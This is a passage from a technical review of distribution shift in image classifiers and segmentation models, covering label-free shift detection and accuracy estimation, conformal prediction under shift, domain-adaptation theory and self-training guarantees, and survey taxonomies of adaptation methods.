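3. Repeat this for many source batches to find out how large the maximum disagreement normally gets.
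4. In use, compute the same number for each batch of target images and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the source values.

With that setting, about 10% of batches should trigger an alarm when nothing has changed. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two image datasets on which the model does lose accuracy. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs that closely imitates CIFAR-10. Detectron, one of the methods they compared it with, also measures disagreement but has to keep the training data and fine-tune a network during use. The methods raised an alarm in these shares of trials:

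| Method | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89% | 99% | 40% | 74% |
| Detectron | 97% | 96% | 37% | 83% |
| Model's class probabilities | 16% | 87% | 7% | 12% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 42% | 69% | 24% | 5% |

With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, the last two methods were hardly better than an alarm that goes off at random 10% of the time. D3M roughly matched Detectron without needing the training data. It also rarely raised false alarms on hospital records from later years, where the model's performance had barely changed, but this evidence comes from patient records, not images. Its results varied a lot between runs. On a heart-disease dataset with batches of 50 patients, it detected the harmful shift 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

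D3M shares a weakness with the output tests. All its alternative predictions come from the final layer, which receives the same features each time. If those features clearly describe the background but contain nothing about the bird, the alternatives will keep agreeing with each other on the target data.

### Estimating the accuracy

An alarm doesn't reveal whether accuracy has fallen by two points or by forty. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence on the target images, which is right only if the model is still calibrated there. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, found a better use for the same numbers. Their method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), chooses a confidence threshold t on labelled source images held back from training, so that

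share of source images with confidence of at least t = accuracy on the source images

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) predicts target accuracy as the share of target images with confidence of at least a threshold t. If source accuracy is 90%, the developer sets t so that 90% of the source validation images pass. If 72% of the target images pass the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 72%. Only the totals have to match, so the images that pass don't have to be the ones the model gets right. ATC can therefore work even when the model is badly calibrated, as long as the same threshold remains suitable on the target.

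Garg and colleagues also tested a method that trains two networks with different random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of target images on which they disagree. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The ATC results use negative entropy instead of confidence, and all models were calibrated with temperature scaling on source data.

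| Target images | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with distortions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subcategories | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| The same 17 classes, new subcategories | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, new subcategories | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

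In the last two rows, the classes stay the same but contain different subtypes, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. ATC was still the best of the three methods, but its average error of 18 points makes it nearly useless for deciding whether to deploy a model. If it predicts 72% accuracy, the true accuracy could be 54% or 90%.

Garg and colleagues analyzed ATC in a simple theoretical model, where a classifier uses one genuine feature and one that only correlates with the class. They proved that ATC correctly estimates the classifier's accuracy as that correlation changes, provided the classifier gives the genuine feature some weight. When the two features conflict, they pull the score in opposite directions, which tends to lower the classifier's confidence. The proof doesn't cover the bird network, which gives the bird no weight. Its confidence never changes,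 so ATC would predict no loss of accuracy. ATC can also overestimate accuracy if the genuine feature is never as pronounced in the target data as in the clearest source examples.

Agreement between models becomes more useful with more than two networks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when researchers plot each pair's agreement rate on the target against its rate on the source, the points often lie close to a straight line. When they do, the networks' accuracies tend to follow nearly the same line. Researchers can draw the agreement line without labels and use it to predict target accuracy. In a simplified example, one pair of networks agrees on 80% of source images and 56% of target images, and another pair on 90% and 68%. The line through these points is target = 1.2 × source − 40, so a network with 85% accuracy on the source should reach about 62% on the target.

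The paper reports better results than earlier methods across a wide range of benchmarks, but does not claim that the pattern always holds. It recommends first checking whether the agreement points form a line. This check is useful because it needs no labels, but it can't confirm that the accuracies follow the same line, since networks that all learned the same shortcut could agree with one another and still be wrong.

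### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that there is no general way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the target without labels. Knowing the source distribution Pₛ(x, y) and the distribution of target images Pₜ(x) exactly is not enough to determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier, unless an assumption about the shift also determines Pₜ(y|x), the correct labels for target images. Estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target, which has its own impossibility results.

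A hypothetical X-ray classifier shows why. It predicts pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow. At the first hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears in 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia and in 30% of those without it, so the classifier is right 80% of the time and 60% of all X-rays contain a shadow. At a second hospital, only 36% do. This has at least two possible explanations:

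- Pneumonia is rarer but looks the same (label shift). A 10% rate of pneumonia produces exactly 36% shadows, and accuracy falls to 72%.
- Shadows are rarer, but each one means the same as before (covariate shift). An X-ray with a shadow still has a 75% chance of pneumonia, and one without has an 87.5% chance of being healthy. Accuracy rises to 83%.

The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show whether the classifier has become better or worse. An estimator that is right in one case must be wrong in the other. To tell which case applies, the hospital needs information from outside the images, such as knowing that it sees fewer pneumonia patients.

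*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity fell in two tests, once because customers became less active and once because a faulty database operation recorded zero activity for half of them. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by giving more weight to past customers who resembled the current ones. When behaviour had really changed, the estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. After the database fault, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for the same assumption.

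One way to detect failure without new labels is to find out what changed and reproduce it on old data with known labels. If a field is now missing for 60% of customers, the team deletes it for 60% of the old customers too. The team also reweights the old customers to match the current population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect, and then scores the model against the old labels. Rerunning the test without one of the faults shows how much fixing it would help.

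Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, this method estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. These experiments mostly assumed that the team had already identified every fault correctly. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

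Leest and colleagues tested only tabular data, but the same approach would suit some changes to images. If a hospital learns that its new system stores X-rays with inverted colours, it can invert its old labelled X-rays and measure the effect directly. A new patient population or a type of tumour absent from the old data is much harder to reproduce.

### Finding the wrong predictions

Even a perfect estimate of average accuracy doesn't prevent individual errors. The usual safeguard is to use a prediction only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise to *abstain* and leave the case to a person. This requires only that correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the confidence doesn't have to be calibrated. Researchers can measure this tendency with the AUC, which here is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than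 a random wrong one.

Abstaining can't catch errors made with high confidence, and confidence leaves out much of what the network has computed. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes this geometrically for ViT-B/16, a vision network that represents each image by 768 numbers, or features, and then reduces them to a single confidence value. Around any image, small changes to the features affect confidence in only one direction of this 768-dimensional space and have almost no effect in the other 767.

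An obvious remedy is to check whether the features look unusual. By itself this works badly, because an unusual image may be easy to classify and an ordinary-looking one hard. One standard detector, which measures the distance to the nearest training images, had an AUC of 0.494 on shifted images with ViT-B/16, slightly worse than chance. Confidence alone had 0.854. Shin and Kim found that most of the useful information in such distances was already present in the confidence, since both reflect how clearly an image belongs to one class. Their detector, CANARY, tries to isolate the rest:

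1. From the features of correctly classified training images, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove these from every image's features. What remains is the *residual*.
2. For a new image, compare its residual with those of training images from the class that the model predicted, and measure the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. Convert both this distance and the model's confidence into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that a high value means "typical of a correct prediction".
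4. Combine the two percentiles as w ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) ln(distance percentile), with w chosen on ordinary validation images.

Comparing an image with its predicted class is important because a blurred cat may look unusual among all images but normal for a cat. The relevant evidence is whether an image the model labels "cat" differs from the cats it classified correctly.

Shin and Kim tested five networks, each on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, for 385 combinations. By their main measure, CANARY ranked predictions at least as well as confidence did in 382 of them, and its largest loss of AUC was 0.0002. It is therefore fairly safe to add, but the gains were small. The average AUC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, an older design with less reliable confidence. The gains were larger for networks whose confidence was worse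 at ranking predictions on ordinary validation images, so developers can roughly predict the benefit.

CANARY also misses errors on shifted images that look entirely typical of the wrong class, because their residuals look normal. For example, if the bird network gave a waterbird on land the same features as a land bird, neither confidence nor distance would reveal the error.

### From images to pixels

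Segmentation makes all three problems harder. An estimator such as ATC can treat each pixel as a separate prediction, but it then predicts pixel accuracy, which can be high even when mIoU is much lower. In the earlier street example, pixel accuracy is 97.6% and mIoU is 62%. CANARY has so far been tested only on whole-image classification, and Shin and Kim leave a per-pixel version to future work.

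A map of each pixel's confidence can show where the model is unsure, but a hospital that wants to send doubtful scans to a specialist needs one score per scan. Averaging confidence over pixels hides uncertainty about small objects. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.99 on 990 pixels of road and cars in a street image, and 0.50 on the 10 pixels of a rider. The average is 0.985, barely lower than the 0.99 it would be if the model were as confident about the rider.

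Measuring agreement within an ensemble avoids part of this problem. Several networks segment the same scan, and the developer compares their outlines of a lesion using the Dice score, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A and B are the sets of pixels that two networks marked. Suppose three networks each mark 100 pixels. The first and second share 90 of them, the first and third share 40, and the second and third share 35. The Dice scores are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.35, and their average is 0.55. An average that low would be a good reason to have someone check the scan. The thousands of background pixels on which all three networks agree don't affect the score.

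This check fails when the networks make the same mistake. If none of them finds a lesion, their empty outlines match perfectly. The check can also miss label flips. Networks that all learned to link indoor scenes with cats may draw the same correct outline around a dog and all call it a cat. Networks that differ only in their random seed are especially likely to share mistakes because they learned from the same images. Training each network on data from a different hospital might help.

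### Conformal prediction and a few target labels

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. The most common version uses a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled images that the model wasn't trained on. Each calibration image gets a score for how poorly the model's output fits the true label, such as 1 minus the probability of that label. For the sets to contain the true label at least 90% of the time, the threshold is the ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score. The set for a new image contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

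With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. The guarantee holds because the new image and the 99 calibration images are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. The new image's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it falls within the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This argument works for any model, but a poor model produces larger sets.

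Under distribution shift, the argument no longer holds, because the new image comes from a different distribution and its score may tend to be higher than the calibration scores. On the source, the bird network's score for the true label is 0.05 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong. The threshold will almost always be 0.05, so each set contains only the bird that the background suggests. Coverage therefore falls exactly as far as accuracy, but the sets look the same in both domains.

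Real losses can be larger still. In Lee's worst task, predicting payment terms, coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7%. In the tasks that failed worst, the prediction sets also shrank, so the models would have looked more certain to a user. A method that continually adjusts the threshold during use restored much of the coverage, but on one task with 459 classes it did so by including at least 74% of the classes in each set.

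Labels from the target restore the guarantee, because a random sample of labelled target images is exchangeable with new ones. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) tested this on Camelyon17 with 200 to 2,000 labels in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. They trained a tumour classifier on images from one hospital and used a target that drew 90% of its images from that hospital and 10% from another. Every method they tried reached 90% coverage overall, even with the smallest calibration sets.

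This guarantee holds only on average across all images. The sets can contain the right answer for almost all easy images but miss it for many hard ones. With standard conformal prediction, coverage fell well short of 90% on images where the classifier was unreliable. Zhou and colleagues therefore use some of the labels to train an *audit model*, which predicts whether the original classifier is right about a given image. If the classifier predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives it a 60% chance of being right, the corrected probabilities are 60% for tumour and 40% for no tumour. The remaining labels are used to set the conformal threshold for these probabilities.

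The audit model raised coverage on the unreliable images, while the prediction sets stayed about as small as those of standard conformal prediction. Retraining the whole classifier on the same few labels produced larger sets that didn't distinguish well between easy and hard images. Recognising when an existing classifier fails seems to take less data than learning the task again. However, the test was fairly mild, since nine in ten target images came from the familiar hospital. An audit model trained on very few labels can also be poor.

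The same labels can also be used to measure accuracy directly. If the true accuracy is 80%, a random sample of 200 labelled target images estimates it with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, whatever the type of shift. ATC's average error on new subcategories is much larger, at 11 to 18 points. The sample has to be random. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, which is a quick way to find out whether a shift is harmful but can misstate average accuracy.

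A specialist may need a day or two to label 200 examples for classification, but labelling 200 street scenes would take about 300 hours at the Cityscapes rate and 660 hours at the ACDC rate.

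## Judging whether unlabelled data can help

Unlabelled images are far cheaper than labelled ones, since a car with a camera can collect thousands of street scenes in a day. Whether they help with adaptation depends on how the source and target domains are related. Under the wrong conditions, adaptation can cause *negative transfer*, where the model ends up worse on the target than before.

### A bound on the target error

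The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all networks of a given design. Then every classifier h in H satisfies

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error on the target, and εₛ(h) is the error on the source, which developers can estimate from held-out source labels. The other two terms are

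½ d(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of | Prₛ[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Prₜ[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

λ = min over h in H of [εₛ(h) + εₜ(h)]

Half the divergence d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between a pair's disagreement rates on source and target images. Estimating it requires no labels. λ is the combined error of h*, the best single classifier for both domains. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10 points and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19%.

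The proof takes three steps. Let ε(h, h*) be the share of images on which h and h* disagree.

1. If h is wrong about a target image, then h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(h*) + εₜ(h, h*).
2. By the definition of d, the two can disagree at most ½ d more often on the target than on the source. So εₜ(h, h*) ≤ εₛ(h, h*) + ½ d.
3. If the two disagree about a source image, at least one of them is wrong. So εₛ(h, h*) ≤ εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*).

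Combining these gives the bound, since εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*) = λ. When developers estimate d from a finite sample, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows.

Nobody can measure λ without target labels, because it includes a classifier's error on the target domain. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, so training on source labels can't be expected to produce a good target model.

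Even when λ is small, the divergence often makes the bound too loose to be evidence for or against adaptation. Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospitals was almost never wrong. If H contains that network and one that always gives the same answer, half the divergence is close to 1, so the bound allows a target error of almost 100%. Yet the pneumonia networks still did clearly better than chance at the other hospital.

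Many UDA methods are nevertheless based on the bound. They train a network to produce features that look alike in both domains, and train a classifier on those features to do well on the source. This reduces the first two terms, but λ now depends on the features too. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes how making the features more similar lowers the divergence but can raise λ. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same features aligns the domains perfectly but makes classification impossible.

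### Aligned features, opposite labels

Such a useless network would at least have a high source error, which would warn the developers. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example without any such warning. Each input is a single number x, and the network shifts both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1:

| Domain | Original input x | Label is 1 if | Shifted input z | Label is 1 if |
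|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | uniform on [−1, 0] | x > −1/2 | x + 1 | z > 1/2 |
| Target | uniform on [1, 2] | x < 3/2 | x − 1 | z < 1/2 |

Before the shift, a classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ = 0. After the shift, the source and target inputs have exactly the same distribution, but their labels are opposite at every point. For example, the source input −0.2 has label 1 and the target input 1.8 has label 0, and both move to 0.8. Any prediction at 0.8 is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Every classifier's source and target errors now sum to 1, so a classifier with a source error of 3% has a target error of 97%, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

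This is also negative transfer. Without adaptation, a source model that predicts 1 for everything above −1/2 would predict 1 for every target input and be right half the time. After perfect alignment, a model with no source error is wrong on every target input.

The network could instead have mapped target inputs to z = 2 − x. They would still have been uniform on [0, 1], but their labels would have matched those of the source. The unlabelled data fit both alignments equally well. In street scenes, the harmful alignment might give real roads the same features as pavements in the game.

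### When class frequencies differ

Aligning the features also causes errors if some classes are more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose a class makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the model predicts this class at the same rate q in both. Its source error is at least |q − 50%| and its target error is at least |90% − q|, so the two errors sum to at least 40 percentage points. A model that is perfect on the source has q = 50% and gets at least 40% of the target wrong.

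Research on fairness uses the same arithmetic for groups of people. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that if a predictor gives two groups the same rate of positive predictions, its error for at least one group is at least half the difference between the groups' true rates of positives. In this example, that minimum would be 20%.

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers partly aligned features:

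εₛ + εₜ ≥ ½ [d(labels) − d(features)]²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The result applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. The bound is weak. With perfect alignment, it is only about 7 points for the 50% and 90% example, and it is 0 for the shifted-intervals example, where the errors sum to 1.

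Pixel accuracy can hide this problem in segmentation. Suppose riders cover 0.6% of source pixels and 0.1% of target pixels. If a model still labels 0.6% of target pixels as riders, at most one in six of those labels can be correct. These errors could lower pixel accuracy by as little as half a point, but they limit the IoU for riders to 17%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an alignment method on three collections of digit images with different class frequencies. In all four pairings shown, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern, but the result doesn't prove that class frequencies were the cause, since aligning the wrong classes could produce the same pattern.

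*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align all features while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" when class frequencies differ between domains. It proposes matching features within each class instead, which allows the frequencies to differ. Without target labels, however, the method has to infer the classes of the target examples.

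### What no algorithm can guarantee

These results concern methods that align features, so a different kind of algorithm might avoid the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked what any algorithm could achieve with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift (the same input has the same label in both domains), a small divergence and a small λ. The bound above shows that a small divergence and a small λ are enough for adaptation. They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of these is not enough.

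A small divergence and covariate shift aren't enough for adaptation to succeed, as an example with a fine grid of points on a line shows. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered ones. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each, so the divergence is tiny for classifiers that answer 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds automatically because no point occurs in both domains. The even points might all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the algorithm receives the same data either way. Its error rates in the two cases sum to 1, so in one of them it gets at least half of the target wrong, however much of this data it has.

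The other theorem covers the case where λ is small but the divergence is not. Suppose the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.85, label 0 from 0.85 to 0.95 and label 1 above that. All target inputs lie above 0.95. The best threshold classifier for the source has its threshold at 0.85 and predicts 0 for the whole target. A common remedy is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. These all have label 1, so reweighting moves the threshold up to 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels are also 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0. λ is at most 10% in either case. The proof makes both cases satisfy covariate shift by placing the source and target inputs above 0.95 on alternating grid points.

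The theorems describe the worst case. Similar photographs usually have similar labels, so real images don't resemble a grid whose labels may alternate from point to point. Adaptation can therefore work well in practice, but only because the images have some further property that these three assumptions don't capture. Ben-David and Urner found settings in which unlabelled target data provably help, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*. The total amount of data must still be very large, but most of it can be unlabelled.

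Recent theory hasn't removed the need for assumptions. In *testable learning*, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, the algorithm must either return a model with low target error or reject the target sample. A hospital might find a reliable rejection more useful than a doubtful model. But *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that even testable learning requires assumptions about the target labels when the model predicts numbers. If the only assumption is that the labels' average square is at most Y, no algorithm with a finite sample can keep its excess error below Y/4 with a failure probability below 1/4.

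*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) reports a more positive result for a family of simpler models. It expresses the value of pseudo-labels as an "effective labeled sample size", which is roughly the number of real labels that would be equally useful. The result assumes pure covariate shift, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation because real shifts are usually mixed.

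### When self-training provably works

In *self-training*, a model predicts labels for the target images and then trains on those pseudo-labels. Two theories explain when this can correct mistakes, even though the model receives no new information about the correct answers.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied shifts that happen in small steps, with unlabelled data from each step. They assumed that a linear classifier can separate the two classes with a margin at every step, that the images of each class move by less than this margin between steps, and that class frequencies stay constant. Under these assumptions, the old model still labels most of the new images correctly, and a new model trained on these labels can restore the margin before the next step.

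Errors can still accumulate. If ρ is the size of the shift as a fraction of the margin, each step multiplies the model's loss by at most 2 / (1 − ρ), plus terms for overlapping classes and limited data. When each shift is half the margin, the factor is 4, so a loss of 0.1% could grow to 6.4% in three steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss does grow exponentially. Self-training can double the loss even when nothing has shifted. According to *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025), later work tightened the bound so that it grows linearly rather than exponentially with the number of steps.

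Kumar and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that gradually rotate by up to 60 degrees, and on portraits of American high-school students, where the model predicts gender. The portrait model learned from photographs taken between 1905 and 1935 and had to classify ones from 1969 to 1973. The target accuracies were:

| Training | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
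| Self-training on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training step by step | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The steps have to change the images themselves gradually. In another test, the intermediate sets mixed upright digits with a growing share of digits turned by almost 60 degrees. Each set was statistically similar to the previous one, but no digit was rotated only part of the way, and step-by-step training reached only 33.5% accuracy. The position of an intermediate step seems to matter less. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) used a single intermediate rotation on a similar task and did best near the halfway point, but other positions were only slightly worse and still better than using no intermediate step.

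The theory fits the shift from day to night better than the shift from video games to photographs, which has no natural intermediate steps. Dark Zurich's twilight images could serve as the intermediate step, and the class frequencies should stay similar because the streets are the same. Experiments are needed to tell whether twilight is close enough to both day and night for the theory to apply. If intermediate images are scarce, researchers can generate artificial ones, as *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes.

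The other theory needs no intermediate domains. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call two images neighbours if small changes, such as crops or changes of colour, could make them nearly identical. A class has *expansion* c if the neighbours of any small group V of its images make up at least c times as much of the class as V does:

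P(neighbours of V) ≥ min{c · P(V), 1}

Suppose V contains the images with wrong pseudo-labels. With enough expansion, many of their neighbours have correct ones. If training also forces the model to give neighbours the same answer, it can't fit both the wrong and the correct pseudo-labels, and fitting the correct majority gives a lower loss.

The guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, and that c is greater than 3. The new model's error is then at most

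2 / (c − 1) · (pseudo-label error) + 2c / (c − 1) · μ

where μ is the share of images that a small change could turn into an image of another class. In this formula, c can't exceed 1 divided by the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. If 10% are wrong in every class, expansion is 6 and μ is 0.5%, the error falls from 10% to at most 5.2%. If 30% are wrong, c can be no more than 3.3, and even with μ = 0 the bound only falls to about 26%.

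It is unclear how often real images meet these conditions. Wei and colleagues illustrated expansion with images from a generative model, where they could search for neighbours among all the images the model can produce. They found correctly classified neighbours for typical mistakes, but this doesn't show that photographs from a real target have an expansion above 3.

The limit on wrong pseudo-labels is simpler to assess, and segmentation models can easily exceed it. The model in the earlier street example gets most rider pixels wrong, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Shortcuts are a problem for both conditions. If the background matches the bird in only half of the target images, half of the bird network's pseudo-labels are wrong. Even if the background matches in 80% of them, the mistakes are all waterbirds on land or land birds on water. Crops and colour changes mostly connect a waterbird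 on land to other waterbirds on land, which have the same wrong label.

### Different classes in the two domains

All of these results assume that both domains contain the same classes. *Universal domain adaptation* drops this assumption. The model has to recognise the shared classes and mark anything that occurs only in the target as "unknown", without knowing in advance which classes are shared. Choe, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, introduced this problem for segmentation, with two benchmarks:

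- From Pascal-Context, a collection of indoor and outdoor photographs, to Cityscapes. The two share 12 classes, and seven others, including people, poles and traffic signs, count as unknown. Pascal-Context also has many classes that street scenes lack.
- From GTA5 to IDD, a collection of Indian street scenes. They share 17 classes. Terrain and trains occur only in the source, and auto-rickshaws only in the target.

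Source classes that never appear in the target can still do harm. If one looks similar to a shared class, the model becomes less confident about the shared class. Many self-training methods for this problem treat low confidence as a sign of an unknown object, so they train the model to label ordinary buildings or pavements as unknown.

Choe and colleagues measured this by testing the same methods on adaptation from Pascal-Context to Cityscapes with different class sets. The table gives the mIoU on the shared classes when the target has no unknown classes. The first three methods assume identical class sets, BUS allows for unknown target classes, and UniMAP is Choe and colleagues' own method for the universal problem.

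| Method | Same classes | Extra source classes |
|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | 46.5 | 35.2 |
| HRDA | 63.2 | 52.0 |
| MIC | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| BUS | 60.2 | 58.5 |
| UniMAP | 64.7 | 59.4 |

Every method lost between 2 and 11 points of accuracy. Choe and colleagues attribute this to negative transfer. However, the comparison has no unadapted model, so the results show that extra classes make adaptation less effective, but not that the models would have been more accurate without adaptation.

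When the target also had unknown classes, MIC scored 48.7 on the shared classes and an IoU of only 7.9 on the unknown ones. UniMAP raised these to 60.9 and 31.3, partly by pairing each target image with source images that contain many of the same classes. But nearly every method in this test, including UniMAP, scored 0 on walls. On the Indian streets, UniMAP scored higher than BUS on auto-rickshaws (34.8 against 29.7) but slightly lower on the shared classes (64.1 against 65.5).

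Knowing the class sets in advance is therefore valuable. MIC was best when both domains had the same classes, and BUS was best overall when only the target had extra ones. For the universal problem, *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives a bound on the target error that compares the joint distributions of images and labels. Because the target labels are missing, the method uses pseudo-labels, so its success again depends on their accuracy.

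### Questions to answer before starting

A team can check whether both domains contain the same classes in a few hours, by looking through several hundred target images and listing what appears. If a source class can't occur in the target, such as trains in a city without railways, the team can exclude it from training. If the target contains new classes, the team needs either labels for them or a method that can output "unknown".

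A large enough difference in class frequencies between the training data and the new setting rules out simple feature alignment. Hospitals can often estimate how common a disease is from their records. For street scenes, one option is to label one random pixel in each of 500 images, which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for a class that covers 10% of pixels. Rare classes need more pixels, but even a rough estimate can reveal a difference that large.

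To check whether people would label both domains by the same rules, the team should decide what the model's output is for and compare that with the source's annotation guide. If the two conflict, for example over how to label kerbs, relabelling the source may help, but unlabelled photographs won't.

An informal test of whether the source contains everything the model needs to recognise is to ask whether a person who had seen only the labelled source images could label the target images correctly. They usually could if only the lighting had changed, but they might not if the target included a type of tumour absent from the source. *From Approximation to Emergence* states formally that if part of the target has no counterpart in the source and its labels are unconstrained, source data can't guarantee low error there.

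If any of these answers is uncertain, labelling a few target images may be worthwhile. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) argues that a few labels can greatly improve adaptation under shifts that unlabelled data alone may not overcome. The team can also use the labels to estimate λ, by training one model on labelled images from both domains and adding up its errors on held-out images from each. λ can't be larger than the sum of that model's true errors, so a low sum is good evidence that one model can serve both domains. A high sum is harder to interpret, because a better model might still exist.

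## Choosing a method: what the reviews say

*Survey on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation for Visual Perception* (Schwonberg, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2023) compares more than 140 adaptation methods, mainly on the move from synthetic to real street scenes. It takes its scores from the original papers and includes no new experiments. A review like this is a good way to find candidates, but its rankings also reflect differences in how each research group trained and tested its model.

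### How the reviews sort the methods

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (Toldo, Maracani and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods by where adaptation happens. Input-level methods change the images, usually to make source images look like target images. Feature-level methods make the network's internal features more alike in the two domains, and output-level methods do the same for its predicted segmentation maps. The review also lists seven techniques, including adversarial training and self-training, and a method can use several of them.

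*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Csurka, Volpi and Chidlovskii, 2021) has a main table with a column for each characteristic of a method, such as the segmentation network, the levels of alignment and whether the method aligns each class separately. The review does not group methods into large families, because most segmentation methods combine techniques. It also covers domain generalisation and source-free adaptation.

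Schwonberg and colleagues keep the three levels and add a *hybrid* group for methods that work on more than one. They distinguish between hybrids whose parts work independently and hybrids in which one part needs the output of another. The distinction is useful in practice because a team can switch off an independent part to see whether it helps.

*Recent Advances in Deep Domain Adaptation Research for Semantic Segmentation* divides methods into four groups: those that look for features common to both domains, those that get a training signal from unlabelled images, those that change image style, and those that add information such as depth. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, review more than 40 methods that use no target images. They separate "classic" methods from those built on foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very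 large and varied datasets.

*A survey on unsupervised domain adaptation in medical imaging* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods and datasets. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) covers many fields, including medical imaging, and groups methods by technique.

AdaptSegNet, a method from 2018, shows how the schemes relate. It trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to predict whether a segmentation map came from a source or a target image. The segmentation network learns to make the two kinds of map hard to tell apart.

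| Review | Main groups | Place of AdaptSegNet |
|---|---|---|
| Toldo and colleagues | Input, feature and output level | Output level, adversarial |
| Csurka and colleagues | None; one column per characteristic | Adversarial alignment of outputs |
| Schwonberg and colleagues | Input, feature, output, hybrid | Hybrid of feature and output |
| *Recent Advances in Deep Domain Adaptation Research for Semantic Segmentation* | Common features, training signals, style, added information | Common features, adversarial |
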